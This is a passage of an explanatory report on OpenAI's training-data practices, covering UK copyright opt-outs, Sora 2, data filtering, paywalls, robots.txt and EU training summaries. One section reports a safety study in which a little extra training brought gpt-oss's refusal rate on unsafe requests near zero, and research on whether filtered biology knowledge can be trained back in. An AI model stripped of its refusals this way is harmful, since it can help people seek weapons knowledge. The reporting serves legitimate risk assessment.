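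The government also found that rights holders and developers disagreed about what an opt-out should apply to. Many rights holders wanted a single reservation to cover every copy of a work, wherever it appeared. Many developers preferred location-based signals and objected to opt-outs that owners could invoke at any time. The government quoted OpenAI's warning about repeated legal reviews as an example of these concerns. OpenAI had promised creators a tool that would apply opt-outs to works instead of websites less than a year before it gave that warning.

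OpenAI did not get the law it had asked for. The government said it would not reform copyright until it was confident that the changes would meet its aims, and proposed to gather more evidence. Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* quoted the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, as saying that the government "no longer has a preferred option". A legal analysis on LexBlog noted that the government had not clearly ruled out option 3 either. British law still requires permission for most commercial copying for AI training, but large developers told the government that they train their main models abroad, where that law does not apply.

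### The Sora 2 reversal

OpenAI tried a different kind of opt-out with Sora 2, a video-generating model it released on 30 September 2025 along with an app for sharing the results. Jackson (2025), in *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character*, reported that owners would have to opt out to keep their characters out of users' videos. Users were soon making clips of SpongeBob SquarePants, Pikachu and Mario.

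Within days Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised rights holders "more granular control", closer to an opt-in. They would be able to decide whether and how their characters appeared, according to Jackson's follow-up, *OpenAI Is Going To Let Copyright Holders Opt Out of Sora 2*. MPR News reported that by 20 October OpenAI had released new policies in response to concerns from Hollywood studios, unions and talent agencies.

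The dispute was about what users could generate, and the new controls did not affect the training data. A studio could stop Sora 2 from producing SpongeBob without removing any episodes from the data used to train it. This fits OpenAI's advice to the UK government to regulate what models produce and leave training alone. Blocking a famous character by name is also easier than the problem Media Manager was meant to solve, because most photographs have no name to block. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was closing Sora.

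## What does OpenAI filter, honour and disclose now, and who checks it?

Without Media Manager, creators still depend on the two kinds of protection OpenAI described before Bletchley: filters the company runs on its data, and robots.txt rules that website owners write. OpenAI has changed both since 2023. The EU now also requires it to publish a summary of the content it uses to train its models.

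### What the filters remove

In April 2025 OpenAI was still giving the same list of unwanted material as in 2023, this time in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), which contains its answers to a voluntary questionnaire published by the OECD. Elsewhere in the answers, OpenAI added child sexual abuse material, violence and "information hazards", meaning knowledge that could do harm if it spread.

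OpenAI also removes duplicates, so that a model isn't trained on the same passage many times and doesn't learn to reproduce it word for word. This makes copying in the model's answers less likely, but one copy of each duplicated work stays in the training data, and the model can still learn from it.

OpenAI wrote that most of its effective testing and mitigation comes after pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from the bulk of its data, because data filters alone "cannot address nuanced and context-specific harms". That is reasonable for harms like harassment, where the same words may be an insult or a quotation in a news story, but less convincing for weapons knowledge, where the UK government was worried about the information itself.

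### Dangerous biology

OpenAI's 2023 statement named no filter for such knowledge. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's safety report for that model, lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content among the material the company filtered out. The data for GPT-4o's text and voice abilities ran up to October 2023, so OpenAI applied this filter to material from before Bletchley, but it may not have had the filter when it wrote the statement.

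OpenAI reused the same filters for gpt-oss, a pair of models it released in August 2025 for anyone to download. It said it had filtered their data "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Filtering matters more for a downloadable model because users can retrain it to stop refusing unsafe requests, but can't so easily retrain it to reveal something it never learned. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, an OpenAI paper, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) brought the larger gpt-oss model's refusal rate on unsafe requests close to zero with a little extra training.

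Besides applying the filters, OpenAI had cut several biology datasets to about half their size for gpt-oss. To test the effect, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. They trained both models to stop refusing and gave them the same biology tests. They expected o4-mini to do better, but the two scored about the same, and they concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

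This is weak evidence against filtering in general. The two models differed in other ways, and the comparison tested halving whole datasets rather than removing the most dangerous passages. A model can learn a fact from the half that remains. The team also interpreted the result more hopefully, as a sign that an attacker might gain little by putting the missing biology back.

More thorough filtering has worked better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers filtered a model's training data and tested the model on a proxy for knowledge useful for making bioweapons. It did no better than chance when it had to complete statements without a list of answers, and its general knowledge was intact. Filtering helped less on multiple-choice questions, where a safeguard added after pre-training did better. But the filtered model was unusually resistant to attempts to train the knowledge back in. *The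 Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites later work that also found filtering harder to undo, requiring orders of magnitude more computing power. It is still unknown whether this is true of models trained on proteins and genomes.

Even if filtering keeps a model from learning dangerous information, the model can still find and use it through a search tool, and ChatGPT can search the web.

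OpenAI says much less about its filters for a recent flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. The data section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one sentence on filtering, and the only purpose it mentions is reducing personal information. OpenAI does credit Astra's better behaviour in part to the make-up of its pre-training data, which suggests that it now selects data partly to shape how a model behaves. It may well still filter hazardous biology, but readers can't tell from the data section.

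### Paywalls and piracy

OpenAI's account of paywalled material has changed several times, and since 2024 it has also described what it does about pirate sites.

| Date | Paywalled material | Pirated material |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Does "not seek" it | Nothing named |
| June 2024 | Avoids crawling sites it knows use paywalls | Excludes known infringing sites, including those on a US government list, and domains that copyright owners report |
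| April 2025 | Not covered in its answer on copyright | Filters out domains it has identified as hosting pirated content |
| September 2026 | Crawler "not designed to circumvent" paywalls | Uses the US list "as a signal" when deciding what to exclude |

OpenAI used its strongest wording in a June 2024 letter to the US Copyright Office, where it said it "affirmatively" avoided sites with known paywalls. Under that wording, the crawler would stay away entirely from the many newspapers that let visitors read a few articles before asking for payment, whereas under the 2026 wording it could collect whatever loads without a subscription.

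OpenAI's wording on piracy has also become looser. In 2024 it said that it excluded the sites on the "notorious markets" list, which the Office of the US Trade Representative publishes each year. Under the newer wording, a list serves only as a signal, so a listed site might stay in the data. OpenAI may have described the same practice more cautiously in a legal document.

Paywalled writing can also reach OpenAI without its crawler. OpenAI listed "pay-walled content" among the data it obtained through partnerships for GPT-4o, which is a legitimate route if the partner owns the rights. Another possible route is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that OpenAI uses for training. According to the November 2025 entry in a PPC Land timeline, Common Crawl supplied paywalled content to AI companies over publishers' objections. The one-line entry gives no evidence, so it shows only that publishers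 were complaining about this route.

Both kinds of exclusion work by website, so a list of pirate sites won't exclude a pirated novel that someone uploads to an ordinary document-sharing service. The statements from 2024 onwards are in the present tense and give no starting date. This makes them poor evidence of what OpenAI had collected by October 2023, and they don't show whether its earlier models learned from pirated books.

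### What a robots.txt rule does now

Website owners quickly adopted the GPTBot opt-out. Calvano (2025), in *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, counted almost 125,000 sites with a rule for GPTBot in August 2023, the month OpenAI published its instructions, and 578,000 by November. Not all of these rules block GPTBot. PPC Land reports that 35.7% of the thousand most popular websites were blocking it by August 2024, up from 5% a year earlier.

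A block on GPTBot now covers more than it did in 2023, when OpenAI described it only as a way to keep the crawler off a site. In its current documentation, OpenAI treats a block as a sign that the site's content should not be used for training. OpenAI also says that it applies GPTBot rules to public web datasets that others have compiled, "where those signals are available". If it does this reliably, a photographer who blocks GPTBot also keeps her site's pages in Common Crawl out of OpenAI's training data. That would close one of the largest gaps in the 2023 opt-out, although copies of her pictures on other people's sites would still be unprotected.

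By contrast, OpenAI's documentation has said since December 2025 that "robots.txt rules may not apply" to ChatGPT-User, the name ChatGPT uses when it opens a page for a user, because the user starts the visit.

Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot* reported figures for the first half of 2026 from TollBit, a company that tracks AI bots. ChatGPT-User had fetched forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that named it in their rules, and on more sites than any other bot of its kind. A rule written in reliance on the 2023 statement therefore often no longer works. The figures do not show OpenAI breaking its current policy, because TollBit calls every such visit a bypass, even when the bot's operator has announced that the rule may not apply.

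OpenAI argues that ChatGPT-User acts like a browser, and nobody expects a browser to check robots.txt before opening a page. But a browser shows the reader the publisher's page, with its advertisements, while ChatGPT may give the reader an answer instead. Perplexity takes roughly OpenAI's view, whereas Anthropic says that all three of its bots obey robots.txt, including the one that fetches pages for users. A site owner who wants to be sure of keeping such bots out has to block them at the server or through a network company such as Cloudflare, which can stop bots it recognises whether or not they obey the file.

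These visits are not training, but OpenAI's documentation could distinguish the two more clearly. OpenAI says it does not train on what its advertising bot collects, but makes no such statement about ChatGPT-User. It also says it may train on people's conversations with ChatGPT, depending on their settings, so text from a blocked page could in principle enter the training data as part of a conversation. OpenAI has not said this happens.

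### What the EU makes OpenAI disclose

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content, using a template from the AI Office. The duty began on 2 August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce it a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on the market when the duty began.

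OpenAI was slow to comply at first. GPT-5.2 went on the EU market on 11 December 2025, but OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, three days before enforcement started. OpenAI was on time with GPT-6 Astra, whose *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September, the day before the model went on the market.

The Astra summary is seven pages long and gives more information about sources than the 2023 statement did. OpenAI trained the model on more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word), more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. These are the form's top brackets and have no upper limit, so OpenAI would report 11 trillion tokens and 100 trillion the same way.

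OpenAI now adds synthetic data, generated by earlier models, to the three sources it named in 2023. The models that generated data for Astra included GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and those for GPT-5.2 included the GPT-4 family. This gives some support to Newton-Rex's objection that an excluded work can influence a new model through an old one.

When asked whether it had commercial licensing agreements with rights holders, OpenAI ticked "other" rather than "yes" or "no", and described "broad partnerships" that may include access to archives. In 2023 it had said plainly that some of its data was licensed.

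Common Crawl is the only dataset OpenAI names. Under the template, OpenAI is meant to summarise the most relevant domain names among the websites its own crawler visited. It listed types of site instead, such as patent repositories, government resources, "document-hosting and sharing services" and "community and general-interest sites". A photographer can't tell from this list whether OpenAI used her website, or the forum where a stranger posted her picture. OpenAI gave an identical description for GPT-5.2.

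OpenAI says it crawled data for Astra from roughly March 2013 to May 2026, and GPTBot is the only crawler it lists. More than ten of those thirteen years came before August 2023, when OpenAI first told website owners how to block GPTBot. In its 2025 answers to the OECD questionnaire, OpenAI said that it filters out domains whose owners have opted out. This filter could also remove pages collected before an owner blocked GPTBot, but OpenAI did not say whether it does.

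In the summary, OpenAI names only one opt-out method, robots.txt. It doesn't mention the image opt-out form it introduced with DALL-E 3 or any way to exclude a single work.

### Who checks?

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades the EU summaries. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) divides the template into 242 points. An evaluator scores each point 0, 0.5 or 1, and important points carry more weight. The scores are combined into a transparency grade, which covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and a usefulness grade, which covers whether people can find it, understand it and act on it to enforce their rights.

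Blankvoort and colleagues searched in January 2026 and found no summary from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The group has since found 80 summaries and publishes the grades in AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*. A selection of the grades follows.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
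| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | NVIDIA | B | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

All six OpenAI summaries graded so far received C+ and D+, which is unsurprising if they share as much text as the GPT-5.2 and Astra summaries do.

The comparison with small developers is a little unfair to OpenAI. The evaluators skip questions that do not apply, so a developer that trained only on public datasets has fewer difficult questions to answer. The scoring also depends on judgement. One person scores each summary and a second checks the result, which is a weaker test than two people scoring separately. But OpenAI can't blame its low grade for usefulness entirely on its size, because NVIDIA did better on both measures. OpenAI could also point out that the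 law requires a summary that is comprehensive in scope, not technically detailed. That would justify not listing every web address, but it would not justify declining to name the most relevant domains.

The AI Accountability Lab found no summary for four OpenAI models that it believes need one: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, gpt-oss and Sora 2. It calls this list preliminary, and some summaries are hard to find. The lab says the AI Office is investigating whether developers have met the duty to publish summaries. Those that have not risk fines.

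These grades measure the document, not the data behind it. A developer could publish a clear, complete summary that describes its dataset wrongly, and an evaluator who sees only the summary might not notice. In 2023 the UK government suggested that companies let outsiders examine the data itself. OpenAI describes no such access in the Astra summary or in its answers to the OECD about data. The outside organisations it names in those answers, such as METR and Apollo, test finished models.

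Outsiders can check the crawlers more directly, by looking in a server's logs for visits from GPTBot's published IP addresses. They can't tell from the logs whether OpenAI obtained the same pages from Common Crawl or removed them before training.

A copyright owner who suspects that OpenAI has ignored an opt-out can also complain to OpenAI. The company has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which includes a chapter on copyright, and its *EU AI Act* help page links to a form for complaints under that chapter. The owner would have to make the case without seeing the training data.
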